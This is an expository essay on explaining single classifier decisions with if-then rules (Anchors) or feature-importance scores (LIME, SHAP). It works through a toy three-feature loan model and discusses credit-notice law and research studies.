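# Explaining a Classifier's Decision with If-Then Rules or Feature-Importance Scores

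## Explaining one decision of a classifier

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one class from a fixed list. For example, a lender's classifier takes a loan application and returns "approve" or "refuse". The items in the description, such as income, age or the amount requested, are its features. Classifiers now usually come from machine learning, where a program fits the function to past cases and nobody writes down the logic. As a result, the applicant, and often the lender, knows the decision but not the reason for it.

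One common way to explain a decision is with a decision rule, a set of conditions that the case meets, together with the class that the model is said to give whenever they hold. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a 22-year-old with no job and no car who is refused a loan of 10,000. According to the rule, the model denies the loan whenever the applicant is 25 or under, has no job and asks for more than 5,000. The other common way is with a list of feature-importance scores, signed numbers that show how far each feature raised or lowered the model's output for this applicant. For the same refusal, "no job" might have a large negative score and "age 22" a smaller negative one.

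A classifier's "output" is ambiguous, because most classifiers produce a number before they produce a class. The number is often an estimated probability, and a threshold turns it into a class. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the default threshold is 0.5, but users can change it. The library's guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, has an insurance example in which the best threshold is about 0.02. Tuning the threshold there changes the class of some customers without changing anyone's probability. Likewise, a lender who raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 refuses an applicant whose estimate is still 0.6 and whom it would have approved before.

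Feature-importance scores are usually computed from the number, and rules from the class. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) follows this standard practice. If a missed payment lowers an applicant's number from 0.9 to 0.8, it affects the feature-importance scores but makes no difference to a rule, because the class is "approve" either way.

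### Who wants one decision explained

People who are refused credit want to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what would change it. In the United States, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a section of Regulation B published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant fell short of the qualifying score is not enough. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, one acceptable way to choose the reasons is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. The result is a crude feature-importance explanation without the numbers. The lender may also leave out the direction, writing "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The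 commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and must be able to challenge the result. Giving the customer the algorithm does not meet that standard. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which describes a changed version of the case that would have received another class.

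A person might challenge at least two kinds of mistake in a classifier's decision. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, includes hypothetical refusals based on both. In one, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. In another, the data were right, but the algorithm based its refusal only on debt collection accounts, although the applicant had an income of £180,000. Applicants can check for the first kind of mistake against their own papers. To object to the second, they have to see which features the algorithm used and judge that it should have used others.

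A developer asks about single decisions for a different reason, which is to learn from examples how the model behaves. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, retell a well-known case in which a model learned to tell wolves from huskies solely by the snow in the background. Accuracy figures would not reveal this fault if the test photographs came from the same collection, with wolves in snow and dogs elsewhere. An explanation of a single "wolf" decision would reveal it if it identified the snow as the reason.

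### One decision or the whole model

Guidotti and colleagues define a black box as a predictor whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but impossible for humans to interpret. An example of the second kind is the loan model whose predictions Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) explained in *Anchors*. It adds up the outputs of 400 decision trees, so an engineer could print all 400 and still not understand why one application failed. Both the engineer and an outsider can query the model, that is, submit a case and read off the answer. Guidotti and colleagues assume that both can do this as often as they like, which they think is realistic for a court case or for a company testing its own product. However, Pedreschi and colleagues point to harder situations, in which the investigator has only a fixed file of past decisions or knows only some of the features.

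A lender can avoid building a black box by training a short list of rules or a small decision tree that a person can read from top to bottom. The model is then its own explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues object that almost no readable rule-based model suits text or images, and that elsewhere such models may not be accurate enough. Only the second objection is relevant to a loan application with a couple of dozen features, and whether it is correct depends on the data. But many people who need an explanation had no say in the choice of model. Pedreschi and colleagues distinguish the developer, who can produce a model and its explanation together, from the investigator, who has to explain someone else's model, usually without its training data. The rules and scores discussed here are post hoc, which means that someone computes them after training without changing the model.

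A post hoc explanation can be global or local. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour on all inputs, for instance with a small decision tree fitted to imitate it. But an imitation simple enough to read will be wrong in places, and Ribeiro and colleagues stress that the reader cannot tell where. A local explanation covers only one prediction. It assumes, as Guidotti and colleagues state, that the boundary between "approve" and "refuse" is probably simple near any one applicant, even if it is arbitrarily complicated across all possible applicants.

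Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a good model's decision boundary must be simple in most neighbourhoods. If the boundary were tangled around every training case, the model would probably have memorised its data and would do badly on new cases. This seems right, but it only covers most cases. The applicant who wants an explanation may well be near a tangled part of the boundary, since people near the boundary have the most reason to ask. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warn that a model can be extremely non-linear even close to a single case.

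To find out how a black-box classifier behaves near a case, we perturb the case by changing part of it, then query the model again and see whether the prediction changes. If a loan application is rejected, but the same application with a higher income is approved, then income mattered. One altered copy tests only one change, so explanation methods make many copies and summarise the predictions as a rule or a list of scores. The perturbation distribution determines which copies are made and how often. For loan data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features named in the rule being tested and take the rest of the row from another real applicant. This can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years at the same address, and the model's predictions for them count as much as any others.

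### A loan classifier with three features

It helps to have a model whose logic is in plain view, so that one can hold each explanation up against the truth. Suppose that a lender's classifier uses three yes-or-no features: a steady income, a clean repayment record, and a guarantor, meaning a person who promises to pay if the borrower does not. It approves an application if

(steady income AND clean record) OR guarantor.

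Applicant A has all three. Applicant B has the income and the record but no guarantor. The classifier approves both. Three yes-or-no features allow eight kinds of applicant in all:

| Steady income | Clean record | Guarantor | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve (applicant A) |
| yes | yes | no | approve (applicant B) |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
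| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | refuse |

This model is easy to understand without help, but an explanation method can use only its answers to queries, as with a real black box. The model outputs a class without a probability, so where a method needs a number, "approve" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0.

For applicant B, the natural rule is "steady income and clean record, therefore approve". It leaves out the guarantor because a guarantor makes no difference when those two conditions hold. A list of scores for B includes all three features. Income and record get equal positive scores, and the missing guarantor gets a negative score because lacking one generally counts against an applicant, even though it did not change the decision for B. Both descriptions are accurate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the question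 behind a list of scores as "which features mattered, and by how much?" A rule suits someone who wants to know which conditions are enough to get this class.

Applicant A's approval is harder to explain because both "guarantor, therefore approve" and "steady income and clean record, therefore approve" are correct rules for A. The rules have no feature in common, and nothing in the model makes either of them *the* reason. A list of scores does not require choosing between them. It gives the guarantor a large positive score and the other two features smaller ones, but a reader cannot tell from these scores that the guarantor alone would have been enough.

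### Precision and coverage

A rule can be true of an applicant and still be a poor guide to the model. Take "steady income, therefore approve", offered as an explanation for A. Four of the eight kinds of applicant have a steady income. The classifier approves three of them and refuses the fourth, who has neither a clean record nor a guarantor. The rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it to which the model gives the same class as the explained case, here 3/4. Its coverage is the share of all cases to which it applies, here 4/8. In symbols, let *f* be the model, *x* the explained case, *R* the rule and *z* a case drawn from the perturbation distribution. Then

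precision(*R*) = P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *R* )

coverage(*R*) = P( *z* satisfies *R* )

"Guarantor, therefore approve" does better, with precision 4/4 at the same coverage. "Steady income and clean record" also has precision 1, but it covers only two of the eight kinds of applicant. Listing every feature of the case always gives precision 1. For A, that rule has three conditions and covers only applicants exactly like A, so it is of little use to anyone else. Extra conditions never widen a rule's coverage, so a good rule has no more conditions than its precision requires.

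These counts treat the eight kinds of applicant as equally common. If only one applicant in ten has a guarantor, half have a steady income, half have a clean record, and the three features are independent, the precision of "steady income, therefore approve" drops from 75% to 55%, even though the model is the same. "Guarantor, therefore approve" keeps its precision of 100% because the model approves every applicant with a guarantor, but its coverage falls from a half to a tenth. A precision below 100% therefore depends on both the model and the perturbation distribution, and it means little to a reader who does not know the distribution.

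Precision in this sense measures how well a rule matches the model's decisions, not whether those decisions are right. If a lender's classifier wrongly refuses everyone under 25, the rule "under 25, therefore refuse" has perfect precision. User precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues call human precision, is a different measure. It is the share of a person's confident predictions about the model that turn out right. A precise rule may help people predict the model, but only an experiment with people can show whether it does.

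Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation to prefer. Some favour scores, because they weigh every feature; the best-known methods for producing them are LIME and SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose method Anchors searches for rules, favour rules because a rule makes clear which other cases it applies to. Others trust only sufficient reasons, which are rules proved to hold without exception. Günther and colleagues argue that neither SHAP scores nor rules with exceptions reveal much about a model with no limit on its complexity.

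## The case for feature-importance scores

LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction as a sum: the features' scores together approximate the model's output for the case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call such methods additive and write the sum as

*g*(*z*′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ *z*′ᵢ

Here *z*′ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if absent, φᵢ is that feature's score, and φ₀ is the starting point before any feature has contributed. LIME and SHAP compute the scores differently.

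### How LIME fits a surrogate

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, appeared in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who later proposed Anchors. It imitates the black box near one case with a weighted sum, called a surrogate, which it builds in five steps:

1. Describe the case in components that a person can read. For text these are words, present or absent, whatever the model itself takes as input. For a photograph they are patches of similar pixels.
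2. Perturb the case by switching off a random selection of components, and do this thousands of times.
3. Query the black box on every altered copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the recorded outputs, using at most *K* components. The coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, LIME chooses the surrogate *g*, from a set *G* of permitted ones, that minimises

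L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*), where L = Σ πₓ(*z*) · ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′) )² and πₓ(*z*) = exp( −*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ² )

L is the surrogate's squared error over the altered copies *z*, and *z*′ is the on-off description of a copy. The weight πₓ shrinks as the distance *D* from the explained case *x* grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω penalizes complexity. It is usually zero up to *K* features and infinite beyond that, which keeps the explanation short. The computation is fast for small models. With 5,000 copies and a model of 1,000 trees, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop.

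The loan classifier, which approves anyone with (steady income AND clean record) OR guarantor, has only eight kinds of applicant, so we can use all of them as copies. (LIME's recipe for text only removes components. Here a copy may also gain one, since otherwise no copy of applicant B would ever have a guarantor.) Start by giving all eight the same weight. Each coefficient is then the difference in approval rate between applicants with the feature and applicants without it. For income that is 3/4 − 2/4, for record the same, and for guarantor 4/4 − 1/4. The intercept comes out at zero:

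*g* = 0.25 income + 0.25 record + 0.75 guarantor

The sum is 0.5 for applicant B, who has the income and the record but no guarantor, although the model approves B and outputs 1. Applicant A, who has all three, gets 1.25, which is more than the model can output. If we count anything above 0.5 as an approval, the surrogate classifies the other seven kinds of applicant correctly, but B is exactly on the threshold. The problem is that B's approval depends on income and record *together*, and a plain sum has no term for that.

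Equal weights are the same whichever applicant we are explaining, so this fit is not really local. Suppose instead that a copy's weight is divided by nine for each feature on which it differs from B, as LIME's formula gives when σ is about 0.67. The coefficients become 0.81 for income, 0.81 for record and 0.19 for guarantor, with an intercept of −0.65. The surrogate now predicts 0.97 for B, and its scores make sense near B, because B would lose the loan by losing either the income or the clean record. But the same surrogate gives −0.46 to an applicant with only a guarantor, whom the model approves. A narrower neighbourhood improves the fit at B but worsens it further away, and LIME's objective does not determine how narrow the neighbourhood should be.

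### How SHAP divides the output

Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights and penalty are heuristic choices. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

To apply the rule, we need to know what a part of the team would win alone. SHAP uses the average output when we know only the features in a set *S*:

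*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*z*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S* ]

With no features known, this is the base value, the model's average output. The score of feature *i*, with *M* features in all, is

φᵢ = Σ over sets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when we reveal the features in random order. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of *i*, which is how much the average output changes when we reveal *i* after the features in *S*. So a SHAP value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of revealing the features.

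Suppose each feature of the loan applicants is true half the time, independently of the others. The model approves five of the eight equally common kinds, so the base value is 0.625. Three features allow six orders, and for applicant B they give these contributions:

| Order of revealing B's features | Income | Record | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, record, guarantor | +0.125 | +0.250 | 0 |
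| income, guarantor, record | +0.125 | +0.500 | −0.250 |
| record, income, guarantor | +0.250 | +0.125 | 0 |
| record, guarantor, income | +0.500 | +0.125 | −0.250 |
| guarantor, income, record | +0.250 | +0.500 | −0.375 |
| guarantor, record, income | +0.500 | +0.250 | −0.375 |
| **Average** | **+0.292** | **+0.292** | **−0.208** |

In the first row, learning that B has a steady income raises the expected output from 0.625 to 0.75, because the model approves three-quarters of such applicants. The clean record raises it to 1, where it stays when we learn that B has no guarantor. In the fifth row, we first learn that B has no guarantor. The model approves only a quarter of such applicants, so the expected output drops to 0.25 before the income and record raise it again.

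For applicant A, the guarantor alone determines the output, so any feature considered after it contributes nothing. A's scores are 0.083 for income, 0.083 for record and 0.208 for guarantor. Each applicant's scores sum to 0.375, the difference between the base value of 0.625 and the output of 1.

Lundberg and Lee defend this division with a uniqueness theorem that sets three requirements. Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores to add up exactly to the output. Missingness requires an absent component to get a score of zero. Consistency requires that if we change the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its score does not fall. Once we have fixed what it means for a feature to be unknown, only the SHAP values meet all three requirements. The equal-weight surrogate above fails local accuracy for both applicants. *Explainable AI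 for Trees* (2019) describes a less obvious failure in Saabas values, an earlier method for decision trees. The scores add up to the output, but the method violates consistency because it does not average over all orders.

The reason there is only one answer is easier to see from Shapley's original requirements, which Sarpong and Commey set out. Any function *v* is a combination of simple bonuses, each of which pays out only when we know every feature in some group. Features outside the group contribute nothing to that bonus and get nothing. Features inside it are interchangeable, so they share it equally. If scores for a combination of bonuses must be the same combination of the separate scores, every score is now fixed. For applicant A, income alone adds 0.125 to the base value and so does record alone, but both together add 0.375. The pair has therefore earned an extra 0.125, and each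 takes half of it. (The guarantor alone earns a bonus of 0.375. Each group that combines the guarantor with other features has a bonus of −0.125, since a guarantor makes the rest redundant.)

Lundberg and Lee prove that a weighted fit like LIME's returns the exact SHAP values if we drop the complexity penalty, average over the unknown features and use a particular set of weights. With three features, these weights are equal for every set of one or two known features and infinite for the empty and the full set. The infinite weights force the surrogate to match the base value and the actual output, so it cannot miss B as the equal-weight fit did. Lundberg and Lee's procedure, Kernel SHAP, needs only queries to the model.

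Exact SHAP scores can take a lot of computation. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so for most models SHAP estimates the scores from a sample. Ensembles of decision trees are the exception, because the TreeSHAP algorithm uses their structure to compute exact scores quickly. In their July 2026 taxonomy of additive methods, Sarpong and Commey consider SHAP strongest on tabular data for this reason. They treat Kernel SHAP as the default for any type of model, but still consider LIME competitive on tabular data when the model is not made of trees.

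### Scores depend on the base value

A SHAP score explains the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output for a reference, so it depends on the reference we choose. Suppose we replace the average applicant with a single reference applicant who has no income, no clean record and no guarantor, and whom the model refuses. The base value is then 0. Applicant B's income and record get 0.5 each, and the missing guarantor gets 0 because B and the reference both lack one. If applicant A is the reference, the base value is 1 and all of B's scores are 0, because the model makes the same decision for both.

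None of these lists is the one true list, because the scores depend on the reference used for comparison. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1. Against a reference of (0, 0), each number gets half the credit, and against (1, 0), the second number gets all of it. They argue that this is correct behaviour, and a fault only if the researcher does not state the reference or presents the scores as the only possible ones. It is hard to disagree, because "why was B approved when the average applicant has a 62.5% chance?" and "why was B approved when someone with nothing is refused?" are different questions. Lenders are in effect choosing a reference when they compare a refused applicant with people who only just passed, as the American commentary allows.

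The base value also affects how to read the size of a score. If a model is a weighted sum of independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP value is

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ ( *x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ] )

that is, the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose a lender's model gives 2 points for each year at the same address, the average applicant has stayed eight years, and this one has stayed three. The score is −10. One more year would add 2 points, not 10, so a reader who takes the score as the effect of a small change will be badly wrong. Sarpong and Commey found this misreading in published work.

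When features are related, as income and debt usually are, we must also choose how to average over an applicant's unknown debt. We can draw debts from all applicants or only from those with a similar income. In the toy example, both methods give the same scores because the features are independent. On real data the scores can differ a lot, and researchers have not settled which method is better. Drawing from everyone produces implausible applicants, while drawing from similar applicants requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend drawing from everyone by default and discussing the alternative when the link between features is structural, such as when one column is computed from another.

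### What a list of scores adds

The rule "guarantor, therefore approve" is correct for applicant A, but it leaves out A's income and clean record, which would have been enough without the guarantor. SHAP gives every feature a score. If we change A's features one at a time, the model still approves A each time, so testing only single changes would wrongly suggest that no feature mattered. Methods that change several features at once avoid this problem.

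Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and limited each model to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words it used. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often had no effect. This is good evidence that LIME finds the right features in models this simple. The experiment did not test whether the sizes of the scores are right, and because LIME reports at most *K* features, it can cover every relevant feature only when there are no more than *K* of them.

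Scores can also include evidence against the prediction. In an example from the same paper, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache have positive scores and the absence of fatigue has a negative one, so a doctor can judge whether the model gave the missing symptom enough weight. A rule lists only conditions that suffice for "flu", so it would normally omit the absence of fatigue. Likewise, a lender can see only from the scores that the missing guarantor counted against applicant B, whose application was approved.

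It matters most that the scores add up when the output is a probability. If an applicant's estimate is 0.55 and the base value is 0.70, the scores account for the whole shortfall of 0.15. Lundberg and Lee also tried to show that people find this kind of division natural. They told 52 people a story in which three men earn a dollar for each question answered by the best of them. The men answer five, four and none, so they earn $5. Shapley's rule gives the first man $3, the second $2 and the third nothing, because either of the first two could have earned $4 and only the first could have earned the fifth dollar. In this task and a similar one about symptoms, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. These participants knew exactly how the payoff worked, so it would be a stretch to conclude that people can read SHAP values from a loan model.

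Scores from different cases can be compared if they share a reference. Income has a score of 0.083 for A and 0.292 for B, which reflects that B's approval depended on income and A's did not. One can also average scores over thousands of applicants, but there is no obvious equivalent for rules. *Explainable AI for Trees* uses local scores to describe a whole model. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tracks how scores are distributed over many cases to detect when a model is applied to a new kind of person, such as someone from an ethnic group missing from the earlier data. LIME and SHAP detected such changes about equally well, but LIME was much slower, and its dependence on a chosen neighbourhood can make it unstable.

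The best-known evidence that scores help a developer comes from an experiment with the wolf and husky model mentioned earlier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with the image patches that LIME scored highest. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. These are large changes, but the study had no group that looked at the same photographs twice without explanations, and it did not compare scores with rules.

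### Whether a score has a scope

The main complaint about scores is that, unlike rules, they have no stated scope. A score of +0.292 for income could hold for B alone or for thousands of people.

An advocate of SHAP can answer that the scores were meant to explain only the model's output for B. They add up exactly to the difference between that output and the base value. This answer seems correct by definition, but it concedes most of the critics' point, since people who see an explanation will use it to guess at other cases.

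LIME's advocates answer instead that the weights specify the scope. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju show that LIME, Kernel SHAP and six other methods all approximate the model near a case, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They also prove that an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood will be inaccurate in some other, unless the model is as simple as the surrogate. For example, the surrogate fitted closely to B fails for an applicant with only a guarantor. The best explanation therefore depends on the neighbourhood, and anyone who publishes scores should state which neighbourhood they used.

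The neighbourhood that a feature-importance score describes can be wider than the word "local" suggests. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) describes a model whose decision boundary lies where the first feature is zero. SHAP and the version of LIME for tables gave that feature a score of the same size at any distance from the boundary, although one would expect it to matter less for cases far away. The paper's remedy, Neighbourhood SHAP, compares each case with a reference population of similar cases.

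One can also measure how well the surrogate fits. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this on the altered copies and showing the user the result. The equal-weight surrogate of the loan model accounts for 73% of the variation in the model's decisions, so a reader who saw that figure would at least have reason not to rely on the surrogate. But a single figure doesn't show where the surrogate fails, and here it fails worst for B.

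More recent work computes the region in which the scores hold. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that looks for the largest cube around a case in which a given explanation stays accurate to a chosen standard. The algorithm queries the model at points inside a cube, then enlarges the cube if it finds no violation and shrinks it if it finds one. The guarantee is only probabilistic. If violations fill 1% of a region, 1,000 random queries will miss all of them less than once in 20,000 attempts, but they could still miss violations that fill a much smaller share.

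In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) replace the cube with a box that has its own lower and upper limit for each feature. They require, for instance, that the surrogate match the model within a set tolerance in at least 99% of the box, with 99% confidence. If the scores wrongly imply that a feature does not matter, the box will be narrow along that feature, which can expose the misleading explanation. Finding the largest possible box is impractical for all but small problems, because the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about 2.7 million for 24 features. Havasi and colleagues therefore settle for a large box, which they assemble from smaller ones over fewer features.

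A box of this kind is a set of conditions, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000 and age between 25 and 40", much like the "if" part of a rule. The complaint about scope is fair when scores are listed alone, but attaching a box fixes this. Within the box, the scores still show how the output rises and falls, which a rule does not. However, the 99% is a share of the box's volume, and real applicants may be concentrated in the other 1%.

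## The case for if-then rules

The conditions of an if-then rule define which cases it covers, whereas a list of feature-importance scores needs a separate statement of where it holds. This was the main reason Ribeiro and colleagues moved from LIME's scores to the rules of Anchors.

### Scores applied to the wrong case

Their example is a neural network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the network predicts "positive", and LIME gives the word "not" a positive score. That score is accurate for this sentence, because "not" reverses the effect of "bad". But a reader who has seen this explanation would expect "not" to count in a film's favour in a review that calls it "not good", where it has the opposite effect. The reader makes this mistake because LIME's list of scores doesn't show which other reviews it applies to, a problem that Ribeiro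 and colleagues call unclear coverage.

LIME's weights imply a scope, but readers can use it only by judging similarity with LIME's distance formula. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that people can do this, even where the model is close to a weighted sum.

The loan classifier, which approves anyone with (steady income AND clean record) OR guarantor, shows how the mistake happens. Applicant B has the income and the record but no guarantor, and the surrogate that fits B closely is about

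0.81 income + 0.81 record + 0.19 guarantor − 0.65

Suppose a new applicant has an income and a guarantor but a poor record. The surrogate gives 0.35, which suggests a refusal, but the model approves. Someone who had instead seen the rule "steady income and clean record, therefore approve" would notice that it does not apply and would make no prediction.

The rule prevents the error only by leaving people without a prediction, so counting wrong predictions isn't enough. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) judge an explanation by how often people think they can predict the model's output from it, how often those predictions are right, and how much effort predicting takes.

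### What counts as an anchor

*Nothing Else Matters* introduced anchors under the name aLIME, for "anchor LIME". An anchor is a rule under which the model will, with high probability, predict the same class whatever the other features are. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is the pair of words "not" and "bad". It applies only to sentences that contain both words, and for those the network almost always predicts "positive".

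A rule *R* is an anchor for a case *x* if *x* satisfies *R* and precision(*R*) ≥ τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ to 0.95. For text, they make the altered copies by replacing words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning, so that the copies stay readable.

Nobody can compute this precision exactly for a black box, because there are too many possible cases to query. The 2018 method therefore requires only that the precision reach τ with probability at least 1 − δ, and among the rules that qualify it aims for the one with the greatest coverage:

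maximise coverage(*R*) subject to P( precision(*R*) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The numbers τ and δ allow for different kinds of error. With τ = 0.95, the model may give another class to as many as one in twenty of the cases that satisfy the rule. With δ = 0.05, there is also up to a 5% chance that the rule is less precise than that because the sample of queries was misleading.

aLIME looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, and treated its length as a measure of the reader's effort. For one person whom a model expected to earn at most $50,000 a year, it found the single condition "no education beyond high school". Short rules usually have wide coverage, but a short rule with a rare condition can cover fewer people than a longer one with common conditions. The later method therefore maximises coverage directly.

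### How the search works

With *M* features there are 2ᴹ possible rules for a case, even if each condition just fixes a feature at its current value. Ribeiro and colleagues do not try them all. Their algorithm builds rules up from nothing:

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Extend each current rule by one more condition that is true of the explained case.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended rules and keep the ten best.
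4. If any of these ten is an anchor, record the one with the greatest coverage.
5. Repeat from step 2, but drop any new rule whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor so far. Stop when no rules are left.

This is a beam search with a beam width of ten. An algorithm that kept only the best rule could never undo a bad early choice. Step 5 saves work without losing anything, because adding conditions to a rule can't increase its coverage.

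Step 3 needs the most queries. Using the same number for every rule would spend too many on clearly bad rules and too few on telling close rivals apart. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule corresponds to a machine. For each pull, the algorithm draws an altered case that satisfies the rule, queries the model, and checks whether the predicted class matches that of the explained case.

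An existing bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, selects which rule to test next. It keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision. To find the best rule, it repeatedly draws one case for the rule with the highest average precision so far and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the first rule's lower bound is above the second's upper bound, or below it by no more than a tolerance ε. Ribeiro and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and an error probability δ = 0.05, so there is a 95% chance that the chosen rule is at most 0.1 less precise than the best candidate. A variant of the algorithm finds the ten best rules in the same way.

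The best candidate rule may still have a precision below the 0.95 threshold. If the confidence interval for its precision includes 0.95, the algorithm draws more cases until the whole interval is above or below the threshold. Even a perfect rule needs dozens of queries to pass. A rule with a true precision of 0.95 has a 4.8% chance of giving 59 matching answers in a row, so fewer than 59 matches cannot exclude that precision at the 5% level. KL-LUCB needs somewhat more queries because it checks the results after every draw.

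For the loan classifier, we can skip the sampling and compute each precision from the eight kinds of applicant, assuming they are equally common. Applicant A has all three features, and applicant B lacks the guarantor.

| Conditions in the rule | Precision for A | Precision for B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| steady income | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| clean record | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
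| guarantor | 1 | does not apply | 0.5 |
| no guarantor | does not apply | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| steady income, clean record | not tested | 1 | 0.25 |
| steady income, no guarantor | does not apply | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| clean record, no guarantor | does not apply | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For A, the search finds "guarantor, therefore approve" in the first round. It stops there because any longer rule would cover at most a quarter of applicants, so it never tests "steady income and clean record", which is also a correct rule for A. For B, no single condition is enough. B's anchor is "steady income and clean record", which reaches a precision of 1 with a coverage of 0.25 in the second round. This rule leaves out B's missing guarantor, although it had a SHAP value of −0.208.

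The anchor for A depends on who else applies for loans. Suppose again that only one applicant in ten has a guarantor, with the other two features as common as before. "Guarantor" still qualifies in the first round but now covers only 10% of applicants, so the search continues to "steady income and clean record", which covers 25%, and returns that instead. The model and the applicant haven't changed, but the two anchors share no conditions. aLIME, which favors short rules, would have stopped at "guarantor" in both populations.

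The search always ends, because the rule that lists every feature of the case is an anchor. For a case near the decision boundary, the rule it finds may be almost that long. Ribeiro and colleagues needed between a few seconds and a few minutes per explanation. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report that explaining an income prediction took about 0.2 seconds for boosted trees or a small neural network and 8.5 seconds for a random forest. They also report that explaining the prediction for one short review took 513 seconds when the classifier was Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

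Yu and colleagues cut this time to 59 seconds by storing half-finished rules. If an earlier review had "best" in its rule and a new review has "nice", their method replaces "best" with "nice" and then adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. The resulting rules are slightly worse, averaging 5.4 conditions compared with 4.3 for the original search. Anchors is therefore fast enough to explain a lender's individual decisions, but still requires a lot of computation for large models.

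### Anchors for real models

Ribeiro and colleagues trained models of 400 decision trees on three datasets about people. The income data come from a census, the recidivism data cover people released from prison, and the loans are from the website Lending Club, where a "bad" loan means late payment or default. These are some of the anchors they found:

| Dataset | If | Then the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
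| Income | no capital gain or loss, never married | at most $50,000 |
| Income | lives in the US, married, works over 45 hours a week | over $50,000 |
| Recidivism | no prior convictions, no prison violations, crime not against property | no new arrest |
| Recidivism | male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, crime not against property | new arrest |
| Lending | FICO credit score at most 649 | bad loan |
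| Lending | FICO score 649 to 699, loan of $5,400 to $10,000 | good loan |

The lending rules show that a low enough credit score determines the decision by itself, while for scores in a middle range, the loan amount also matters. A single importance score for "loan amount" could not show that its effect depends on the credit score.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the recidivism model would be unfair in bail decisions, because race and sex are prominent in its anchors. The way they draw altered cases makes this conclusion stronger than it looks. They take the features outside the rule from another person in the data, so adding "black" to the rule does not change the mix of criminal records among the cases drawn. Adding it can raise the precision only if the model itself responds to race. A rule without the race condition would also have wider coverage, so the search would normally have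 returned that rule if it had been precise enough.

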